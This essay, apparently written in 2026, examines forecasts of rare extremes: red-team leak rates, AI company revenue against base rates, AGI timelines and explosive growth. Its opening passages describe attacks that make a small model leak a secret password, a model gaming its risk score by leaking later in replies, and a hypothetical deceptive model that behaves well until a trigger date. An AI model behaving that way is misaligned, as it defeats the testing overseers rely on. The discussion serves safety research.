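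In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. The forecast used 44 prompts to predict the worst of 891. An algorithm's strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. The new training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for training that only lowered the risk. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely. In a simple game where an agent had to avoid traps, the new training reduced the error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training. A gentler version of the new training reduced the error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts.

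A model trained this way might learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer. The password score covered only the start of each reply, so a model could score well by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after. But the algorithm had generated its attacks against the original model. The experiment does not show how accurate the forecast would be if someone with access to the trained model designed new attacks.

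### Estimating failures that nobody can find

Some failures may be almost impossible to trigger in testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of such failures from a model's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one.

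Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. The chance that all 20 are active is 1% if they always occur together, but 10^−40 if they are independent, which is too small to detect by sampling. The method therefore depends on knowing how the features are related. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its simplest approach, which models a network one layer at a time, can lose this information. In one of its examples, the approach assigns a 50% probability to an output that is certain to occur.

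In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often models with one, two or four layers would produce a particular next word or symbol. They studied outputs with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One method splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs provide 100 million artificial states. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output.

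Importance sampling fails when nobody can find such an input. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input. Researchers can still easily estimate the chance of a given output by treating the outputs as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common steps. A chance of 1 in a billion, for example, is the product of nine chances of 1 in 10. Their method was less biased than recombining internal states, which tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. They note that a safety auditor might still prefer the overestimates if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. These experiments also used models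 with no more than four layers, so they provide little evidence about whether either method would work on a large model.

### When deployment differs from testing

Most of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes. In the password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others. Their training corrected most of this error, but only because it used samples of the deployment prompts.

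Small changes in wording can also make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues found that one rewording of a request about spreading prejudice raised the estimated chance that a model would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. It was the worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack. An attacker could try thousands and keep those that work, but Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers.

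Developers can make their tests more realistic by using past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took the openings of conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. Before they saw the results, they predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, and they report that the method gave informative estimates of the actual rates. But past conversations cannot include uses that people discover only after a more capable model comes out.

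Even a perfect forecast of harmful outputs would leave the amount of harm uncertain, because many harmful answers have no consequences and a single one could contribute to a disaster. The probability of eliciting a harmful output also cannot exceed 100%, whereas losses can far exceed any on record. Success at forecasting these probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work for losses.

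## AI company revenue tested against corporate history

In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected that its annual revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. Analysts compared the projection with the growth of past companies and found no precedent. 2029 is still three years away, but revenue for most of 2026 already provides a partial test of the comparison.

### The record of listed companies

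In *Bayes and Base Rates*, a Morgan Stanley report, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) calculated that the projection implies growth of 108% a year, or a 39-fold rise in five years. Their reference class is American listed companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. The data contain 18,897 five-year records from 2,229 such companies between 1950 and 2024. Average growth was 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, and no company grew by 108% a year.

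Under a normal curve, the projection is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^21. Mauboussin and Callahan caution in an endnote against taking that figure literally, because real growth rates have fatter tails. About 0.1% of companies, or about 19 of the records, grew by 55% to 60% a year, whereas the normal curve predicts 0.05 records. The curve underestimates the frequency by a factor of nearly 400 at about half the projected growth rate, and the error gets larger at higher rates.

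### Estimating the chance of a 39-fold rise

A company that grows by 55% a year for five years ends up nine times as large. If the multiples beyond that point follow a power law, the chance of a 39-fold rise is roughly

0.1% × (9/39)^α

The right α is unknown, but 1 to 2 is a plausible range. The table compares the results for α = 1 and α = 2 with those from the rule of three (3/N) and Laplace's rule, two methods for estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

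| Method | Chance of a 39-fold rise in five years |
|---|---|
| Normal curve | 1 in 10^21 |
| Power law, α of 2 | 0.005%, or 1 in 19,000 |
| Laplace's rule, counting records | 0.005%, or 1 in 19,000 |
| 3/N, counting records (upper limit) | 0.016%, or 1 in 6,300 |
| Power law, α of 1 | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,400 |
| Laplace's rule, counting companies | 0.045%, or 1 in 2,200 |
| 3/N, counting companies (upper limit) | 0.13%, or 1 in 740 |

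The power law figures are rough. The 0.1% figure leaves out companies that grew by more than 60% a year, and including them would raise both estimates. An α of 1 implies about four 39-fold rises among the records, but the records contain none, so the tail is probably thinner than an α of 1 implies.

Counting companies instead of records raises the upper limit more than eightfold, because each company supplies eight or nine records on average. Many of these records cover overlapping years, so 18,897 overstates the amount of independent evidence. Counting each company once probably understates it, because a company's growth in the 1960s is a poor guide to its growth in the 1990s. Mauboussin and Callahan put the chance below 0.1% by both rules, but 3/N is that low only if N is well above the number of companies.

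All the estimates are low, but all except the normal curve's are high enough for new evidence to change the forecast. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend starting from the base rate and revising it as results arrive. As reasons to revise it upwards, they cite ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months and OpenAI expecting revenue of about $13 billion for 2025, a rise of about 250% in one year. They do not calculate a revised probability, but an example shows how large the revision could be. Suppose that half of the companies that eventually grow 39-fold start with a year as good as OpenAI's, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all other companies. One such year would raise a 0.02% chance to about 9%, but a chance of 1 in 10^21 would remain below 1 in 10^18.

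### Closer comparisons

Mauboussin and Callahan then repeated the comparison with 2025 as the starting year. To reach its projected $200 billion in 2030, OpenAI would have to grow 73% a year from $13 billion. None of the nearly 3,700 records that began with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion showed such growth, nor did any of the 16,400 that began with at least $6.5 billion. This reference class accounts for OpenAI's size but not its recent growth. OpenAI had just more than tripled its sales, which most companies with $13 billion in sales have not done.

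Mauboussin and Callahan applied the same test to Oracle, which forecast that its cloud business would grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. No company that started with sales of at least $5.6 billion had grown that fast. But Oracle as a whole had sales of $57.4 billion, and if its other businesses stood still, it would need to grow only 30% a year to meet the forecast. They acknowledge that they are comparing a division with whole companies. A division could have grown this fast inside a large company without appearing in their data, so the lack of a precedent is weaker evidence against Oracle's forecast than against OpenAI's.

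In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, looked for companies whose revenue had grown as OpenAI's had. It found four American companies in fifty years that went from less than $1 billion in revenue to more than $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google later passed $100 billion, and it took ten years. OpenAI was projecting $100 billion for 2028, three years after passing $10 billion, and Epoch AI found no company that had made that jump so quickly. Tesla and Meta, the fastest American companies, took seven years, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five.

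Those four companies had grown about as fast as OpenAI, so they are a better comparison than thousands of slow-growing ones. But none of the four succeeded, and with so few cases, the 17% chance that Laplace's rule gives the next company comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption. The search may also have missed some companies, since it relied on AI models and spot checks instead of a complete database.

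The result also depends on the chosen thresholds. The chipmaker Nvidia took eight years to achieve the same tenfold rise, but nearly all of it happened in two of those years, when revenue more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other companies, Cheniere and the drug maker Gilead Sciences, that had doubled their revenue in a year from a starting point above $10 billion. Revenue at both stopped growing and then fell within two years.

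The base rate may be rising. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) lists how long companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. Microsoft took 28 years, Google 14 and ByteDance six. Part of this trend is due to selection, because a company that passed $1 billion in 2017, as ByteDance did, and will take 20 years to reach $100 billion can't be on the list yet. Inflation and economic growth also make a fixed $100 billion target easier to reach over time.

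Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up from May, stresses that base rates change and that nothing in the past makes OpenAI's projection unachievable. It adds that businesses built on software and other intangible assets have shown they can grow fast. On the other hand, there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950, and most of the companies with the fastest sales growth got there through mergers. If mergers account for many of the companies that grew by 55% to 60% a year, the 0.1% calculated above is too high for a company that has to win its own customers. Epoch AI's comparison avoids this problem because it left out growth that came mainly from mergers.

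### Revenue and run rate

Most news reports about AI companies give revenue as a run rate, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned almost nothing in the previous eleven months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, explains that the period can be a quarter, a month or a day, and that OpenAI declined to comment on its method. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds projected customer usage to its subscription income, so part of its run rate is a forecast.

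If revenue grows steadily and triples in a year, the year-end run rate is about 1.65 times that year's revenue. FutureSearch's figures for OpenAI in 2024 fit this, with an estimated run rate of $6 billion in December and revenue of $3.7 billion for the year.

| Company and period | Revenue in the period | Run rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $6 billion in December |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $13 billion | about $21 billion at the end of the year |
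| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $50 billion at the end of September |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $65 billion at the end of July |

Mauboussin and Callahan's base rates are for annual revenue. Comparing OpenAI's 2025 revenue with its run rate in late 2026 would give almost fourfold growth, but its annual revenue will probably have grown less than threefold.

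Adding the two companies' revenues together is also a problem because they count sales through cloud companies differently. *Anthropic's results are "good but not good enough"* (Zhao, 2026), a Chinese news article, cites Goldman Sachs's explanation that Anthropic counts everything customers spend on its models through cloud companies as revenue and records the cloud companies' share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps. The combined figure is useful for following growth over time, but it overstates what the two companies would report under OpenAI's definition.

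### Results in 2026

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025, so growth sped up as the companies got larger. The base rates would lead a forecaster to expect growth to slow as companies get larger.

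For OpenAI alone, simple extrapolation did far better than the base rate over this period. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that the company's run rate had grown 3.2-fold a year since the end of 2023, reaching $13 billion in August 2025. Another year at that pace would have brought it to about $42 billion, and the actual figure was over $40 billion. Growth at the historical average of 7% would have brought it to only $14 billion, and growth of 60% to $21 billion. FutureSearch's forecast was also too low, although it had studied OpenAI's products one by one. Its median forecast in May 2025 was a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, which OpenAI passed about a year early.

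Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimates that revenue barely grew between July and September. Zhao reports a calculation that puts monthly growth at 3.4% to 6.6% in August and September, down from about 33% earlier in the year. Even those lower rates would compound to between 49% and 115% over a year, far above the average for large companies.

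OpenAI's slowdown was sharper. Forlini reports that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's target. The run rate would have reached about $61 billion if it had grown 3.2-fold a year since August 2025. But two flat months are weak evidence about the next three years. In April, Roytburg (2026) described a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue goals, yet Landymore reports that revenue then grew by 50% between the second and third quarters.

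The original projection of $145 billion in 2029 now looks much less extreme. Huxiu's *OpenAI Is Trapped in Growth* (2026), another Chinese article, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies revenue of about $10 billion for OpenAI that quarter and a little under $7 billion in the second quarter. If OpenAI brought in just under $6 billion in the first quarter and matches the $50 billion run rate in the fourth, its 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion. Steady growth of 108% a year from 2024 would have given only $16 billion this year. To reach $145 billion in 2029, OpenAI would need to grow by about 60% a year for three more years. Such growth is still rare, but Nvidia more than quadrupled its revenue in two years from a slightly smaller base.

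Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown even more, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, a 12-fold increase. If it now stayed flat for four years, its growth over the five years would still average about 65% a year, higher than the 55% to 60% that 0.1% of past companies reached. Growth of 34% a year over those four years would bring the five-year increase to 39-fold.

You and Bye describe two interpretations of the revenue growth in 2026. It may have been a temporary surge that began when AI coding programs became good enough for widespread use, much as ChatGPT's launch produced a surge in 2023. Revenue would then level off as those programs reached most of their likely customers. Alternatively, each improvement in AI may open up new kinds of work and start another surge. The base rates cannot show which interpretation is right, because they mix companies that had one successful product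 with companies that had several.

### Learning from one extreme case

If OpenAI does reach $145 billion in 2029, that alone would not show that the base rate was wrong. If each record has a chance of between 0.005% and 0.02%, 18,897 records should contain between one and four such rises. Adding one success to the records would only double the estimate from Laplace's rule, from about 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 9,500. A forecaster who knew only the next company's size would still give it a very small chance.

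A success would, however, be decisive evidence against the normal curve. It would also be evidence that AI companies grow by a different process from most companies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to a process under which one AI company in ten grows 39-fold, and otherwise uses the base rate of 0.02%. The overall chance of such growth is then about 0.12%, six times the base rate. If the company succeeds, the forecaster should raise the 1% to about 83%. The forecast for the next AI company should therefore rise greatly, even though the forecast for an ordinary company hardly changes.

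That calculation assumes that the forecaster chose the company without regard to its growth. Mauboussin and Callahan chose OpenAI because its projection was so unusual, and OpenAI was not the fastest-growing AI company. Epoch AI calculated that, since each reached a run rate of $1 billion, Anthropic had grown about 10-fold a year and OpenAI about 3.4-fold. Anyone who now cites Anthropic as proof that base rates fail is choosing the company after seeing how fast it grew. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell similar products in the same boom, so their success counts as little more than one independent case.

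A missed projection would be just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI's revenue were $100 billion in 2029, it would fall almost a third short of the projection, yet would still have grown 27-fold in five years, or 93% a year. A forecaster who had given the projection a 0.1% chance would be right that OpenAI would miss it. But anyone who had expected growth near the historical average of 7% a year would have underestimated 2029 revenue by a factor of about 19, and scoring the projection only as a hit or a miss would hide that error.

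A better test would start with every company that had more than tripled its revenue in a year from a base of at least $2 billion and record how much each one grew over the next four years. Forecasters could then judge how much weight to give one exceptional year. The sample would need to include private companies as well as listed ones, because all of OpenAI's growth happened while it was private, as did Anthropic's until November 2026.

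## Forecasts of transformative AI and explosive growth

A forecaster can compare OpenAI with thousands of past companies, but the world economy has only one history, and nobody has built transformative AI before. Forecasters have estimated probabilities from this limited record in two ways. Some use the length of time people have tried and failed to build advanced AI to estimate when they will succeed. Others fit a curve to thousands of years of world output and extend it.

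### Decades of trying without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what probability a hypothetical person who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, should assign to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that no one has yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

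Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. By the end of 2020, there had been 64 years of research without AGI, so the rule gives a 65/81, or 80%, chance of another 16 years without it. Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research.

The generalised rule replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability f, which the forecaster chooses. It also has a number of "virtual successes" v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

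v / (v/f + n)

The forecaster reasons as if they had already seen v successes in v/f trials. If v is 1 and f is 1/2, the formula becomes Laplace's 1/(n + 2). For large n, the chance of no success in n trials falls in proportion to n^(−v), so v is the tail exponent of the waiting time. Davidson favours a value of v for which a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 a year gives about an even chance of AGI within 300 years, as a v of 1 does.

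To choose f, Davidson uses reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, with 1 in 300 as the central value. The first class has the same flaw as other lists made with hindsight, because nobody can be sure that an ambitious technology is feasible until someone has built it.

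With an f of 1 in 300 and a v of 1, the yearly chance of AGI falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that AGI is far away. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

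Davidson also counts trials by percentage increases, either in the total number of researcher-years or in the computing power (compute) used to develop the largest AI systems. Suppose compute doubled 20 times in the field's first 60 years and then doubles 10 times in the next ten. At the old pace, a chance of 1 in 300 per year is equivalent to 1 in 100 per doubling. Over the next decade, the formula gives a 2.7% chance of AGI if the forecaster counts years and 7.8% if they count doublings. Counting doublings gives a higher chance because it treats a decade of rapid investment as many more attempts than a decade at the old pace.

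The table shows Davidson's chances of AGI by 2036 for different trials and first-trial probabilities.

| Trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The estimate for 2100 is 20%. The overall estimate starts with a weight of 30% on each kind of trial and 10% on the possibility that AGI cannot be built. Davidson says these weights come from intuition.

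A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method, objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a probability. Davidson answers that the trials need not be real, because the formula is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly. This answers the objection about trials, but choosing the distribution is still difficult.

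If no system yet meets Davidson's strict definition of AGI, six more years have passed without it. With the central f, the yearly chance has barely changed, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen from about 4% to 2.6% because fewer years remain. The rule produces this fall even if AI improved enormously in those six years, since it takes into account only that AGI did not arrive.

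Davidson intended the result as a prior to be updated with other evidence, and the evidence since 2021 is substantial. If the progress of the past six years was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not, the 2.6% would become about 21%. The choice of that multiplier now affects the forecast far more than the six failures do.

### Growth that speeds up

Farming and industry each brought a large rise in the growth rate of the world economy. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponential curves. The faster-growing curves start smaller, so each stays negligible for a long time and then overtakes the slower ones. This produces a sequence of growth modes corresponding to toolmaking, farming and industry.

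Hanson then extrapolated from the earlier transitions and suggested that the next mode would double output in a matter of days, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Round numbers illustrate how such a figure arises. If output doubled every 200,000 years in the first mode, every 1,000 years in the second and every 15 years in the third, the doubling time fell by a factor of 200 and then by a factor of 67. Another fall of similar size would bring it to between 27 and 82 days.

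Roodman replaces the separate modes with one equation, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s · y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. One reason to expect a positive B is that a larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. The solution of the equation is

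y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

which becomes infinite when the time t reaches T.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 years and the one after that 9.3. These times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years, which is how output could become infinite by a definite date.

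The full model adds depreciation and a random shock at every moment, so a plague or a change in climate can delay growth by centuries. It treats actual history as one of many paths the economy could have taken. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and most of them fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier estimates. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that this never happens. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* adds that the model gives an even chance of 30% annual growth by 2043.

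Roodman acknowledges that infinite output is physically impossible and suggests reading the result as a direction instead. Output might rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed a resource it depends on. The figure of 1 in 10^69 assumes that the equation is right, so it has no more practical meaning than the 1 in 10^21 that the normal curve gives for OpenAI's revenue.

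The model can already be compared with a few years of new data. Without shocks, the equation reaches infinity in 1/(B·g) years, where g is the current growth rate. To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have to be growing by about 9% a year now. Stan (2026), in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*, reports that the head of the International Monetary Fund thinks AI spending is holding world growth near 3%. At 3% growth, the formula gives a date of about 2087. The gap already existed in 2019, when a 2047 date implied growth of about 6.5%. Roodman's median therefore relies on the economy returning to a curve that it has fallen well below.

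Earlier forecasts of this kind have failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks ago. Population growth had slowed to about 1% a year by 2020, because families in richer countries have fewer children. The equation fitted the historical data well, but the forecast failed because the process that produced those data changed.

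AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates from several past periods to estimate when output would become infinite. The estimated date is between 1700 and 2000 using data from about 0 to 500 CE, around 2100 using data from 500 to 1000 CE, and in the late 20th century using data from 1300 to 1950. The first and last of these forecasts have already proved wrong. The method is more useful as a warning that growth can change a great deal than as a way to predict when it will change.

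### How reliable are the early figures?

Roodman's estimate of B depends on how slowly the economy grew in the distant past, but nobody measured output in 10,000 BCE. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel calls most premodern data extremely unreliable. He traces the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a widely used series by the economist Michael Kremer to a single source. A curve can fit such points closely because whoever estimated them assumed steady growth between a few guesses.

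Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. He thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) gives some support to the idea of a continuing trend. In its plot of doubling time against world output, the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. However, AI Impacts describes this analysis as very crude, and the analysis relies on the kind of early figures that Garfinkel distrusts.

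The three accounts of the same history lead to very different forecasts. If the industrial revolution was one in a sequence of growth modes, another could follow in which output doubles within weeks. If it was part of one accelerating curve, the growth rate should keep rising as the economy expands. If it happened once and is over, history provides little reason to expect anything other than growth of a few percent a year.

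Garfinkel also doubts that one variable and a few constants could describe ten thousand years of economic change. A commenter on his essay replies that Kahneman and Tversky showed the value of ignoring the details of a case, at least in near-term forecasts. But ignoring those details improves a forecast only if the record of other cases is good enough to replace them. Their textbook project could be compared with a record of similar teams, each of which had either finished or not, whereas Roodman's model relies on a single economy, and most of the early data are estimates.

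### How large was the industrial acceleration?

People who expect explosive growth often cite the industrial revolution as a precedent. Output per person in the United Kingdom grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913 (Clancy 2026, *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*). The growth rate therefore rose about 15-fold. Someone in the 1700s who dismissed a tenfold acceleration as absurd would have been wrong, so sceptics today may be wrong too.

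Clancy considers this argument overstated. Single years of growth at ten times the long-run average were relatively common before industrialisation, when that average was close to zero, and are much rarer today. Suppose yearly growth used to have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, mostly because of good and bad harvests. Ten times the average of 0.07% was 0.7%, and growth would have exceeded that in about 45% of years. If growth today averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, ten times the average is 20%, which is nine standard deviations above the average.

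Clancy therefore measures the acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth. An equally large acceleration today would raise growth in the richest economies to about 2.8% a year. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of applying the British record to an economy that now grows 2% a year.

| Measure of the acceleration | Size in the United Kingdom | Growth after the same acceleration today |
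|---|---|---|
| Ratio of new growth to old | about 15 | about 29% |
| Percentage points added | 0.95 | about 3% |
| Standard deviations of yearly growth | Clancy's calculation | about 2.8% |

Only the first row yields explosive growth, and it deserves little confidence. It depends on dividing by a number close to zero, which makes it the row most sensitive to errors in the medieval data. If the early growth rate was half of 0.07%, the ratio implies growth of 58% today, and if it was double, about 15%. The same errors would change the second row by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

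Clancy's measure may understate the relative size of the industrial revolution because it uses yearly growth figures. Growth swings widely from year to year when a bad harvest is followed by a normal one, but these swings mostly cancel out. In medieval England, 0.7% growth was ordinary for a single year but would have been extraordinary if sustained for a century. If recessions today have more lasting effects than bad harvests did, measuring the industrial revolution against the variation in growth over whole centuries would give a figure above 2.8%, though there are too few centuries to say how far above.

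The analysis makes the industrial revolution a weaker precedent for growth of 20% or 30%. It cannot rule out that AI will raise growth through an unprecedented mechanism, and the case for explosive growth now relies mainly on such a mechanism.

### The case for explosive growth

In the models that Roodman builds on, a larger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and those ideas make the economy grow. This loop weakened once richer families had fewer children. If AI could do research, companies could use their output to add researchers by building computers, and the loop would no longer depend on the birth rate. This argument partly answers Garfinkel, because it would hold even if every figure for the ancient world were wrong.

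Automation could speed up growth even without new ideas. When companies add machines but not workers, each extra machine produces less, because it has fewer people to run it. If machines did all the work, this limit would disappear. In a simple textbook model, output is then A times the stock of machines, people invest a share s of it, and a share d of the machines wears out each year. The economy grows at the rate

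growth rate = s · A − d

An economy grows 10% a year if it invests 30% of its output, its yearly output is worth half its stock of machines, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. If better technology doubles A, the ratio of yearly output to machines, growth rises to 25%.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that standard theory allows such rates. They are "extremely bullish" on AI and believe that an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

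They argue that explosive growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

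The second assumption is the least obvious. A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. If automated industries grow by 30% a year and receive half of all spending, they add 15 percentage points to growth. But abundance makes their products cheaper, and people may spend more of their money on land, live performances or personal care. If the automated industries' share of spending falls to a fifth, they add only 6 points. The slowest sectors then limit growth in the whole economy, however fast AI improves.

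How much the list lowers the probability depends on whether the assumptions are independent. If each has a 60% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 8%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 60%. The assumptions are probably partly correlated, since AI that could automate research would also make it easier to automate other work. The argument is strongest over a short period, because factories, laws and habits take years to change. Moll and Imas limit their claim to this period and make no forecast for 2080.

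They also recommend thinking about the level of output before its growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This shows how large the claim is, but a forecaster who finds a hundredfold increase absurd is relying on the same intuition that would have failed in 1700.

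Forecasts from people close to the AI companies are much higher. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10% to 15% a year, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on an economy that doubles every year in the 2030s. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a more detailed forecast at the October 2026 annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. According to Cailianshe's *AI Could Raise US GDP by Nearly 50%* (2026), a Chinese news report, in Anthropic's internal model AI could under certain conditions raise US output by nearly 50% by 2030, from a little over $30 trillion to $44 trillion.

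That increase would require growth of about 10% a year for four years, if the figures exclude inflation. After one year of 2% growth, the economy would need to grow about 12% a year to reach the same total by 2030, and after two such years, about 18%. Growth data will therefore provide a clear test of the forecast soon. Even 10% growth would be only a third of the 30% a year that usually defines explosive growth. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's published economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

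Clark expects rapid change because AI speeds up science. In *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the newsletter that reprints the speech, he writes that AI has begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own, and that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Clark had unusually good information about AI when he made the forecast, but he also had a reason to be optimistic, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

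Economic statistics do not yet show growth accelerating. US output grew at an annual rate of 1.75% in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), despite rapid growth in business spending on technology. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and in July reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". These results are evidence against forecasts of explosive growth by 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because both proponents and skeptics of explosive growth would expect ordinary growth in the years before AI had automated most work.

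### Two or three revolutions

All the historical arguments rely on the same few events. The world economy has accelerated sharply two or three times, depending on whether toolmaking counts along with farming and industry. Roodman's small standard error for B reflects many estimates of world output, but most of them cover the long periods between accelerations, so they add little independent evidence about how growth changes.

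As in Davidson's method, even the estimated frequency of growth revolutions depends on what the forecaster counts as a trial, and the historical record doesn't show which choice is right. Suppose there were two revolutions in the past 10,000 years, during which world output doubled about 16 times. At 3% growth, the next doubling will take about 23 years. Laplace's rule gives a 0.7% chance of another revolution in that time if each 23-year period is a trial and a 17% chance if each doubling is.

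The size of the next acceleration is even less certain. A tail exponent estimated from two cases would have a relative error of about 71%, or about 58% with three cases. These figures assume a power-law tail, which cannot be tested with two or three cases. Belzile and Davison's minimum of about 20 cases cannot be met.

In the earlier example of growth modes, the doubling time fell by factors of 200 and 67. If the logarithms of these factors are draws from one bell curve with an unknown average and spread, the 90% range for the next factor runs from about 0.3 to 47,000. Output would then double every 53 years at the low end and every three hours at the high end. This range includes both Hanson's prediction of a doubling time of days and growth slower than today's.

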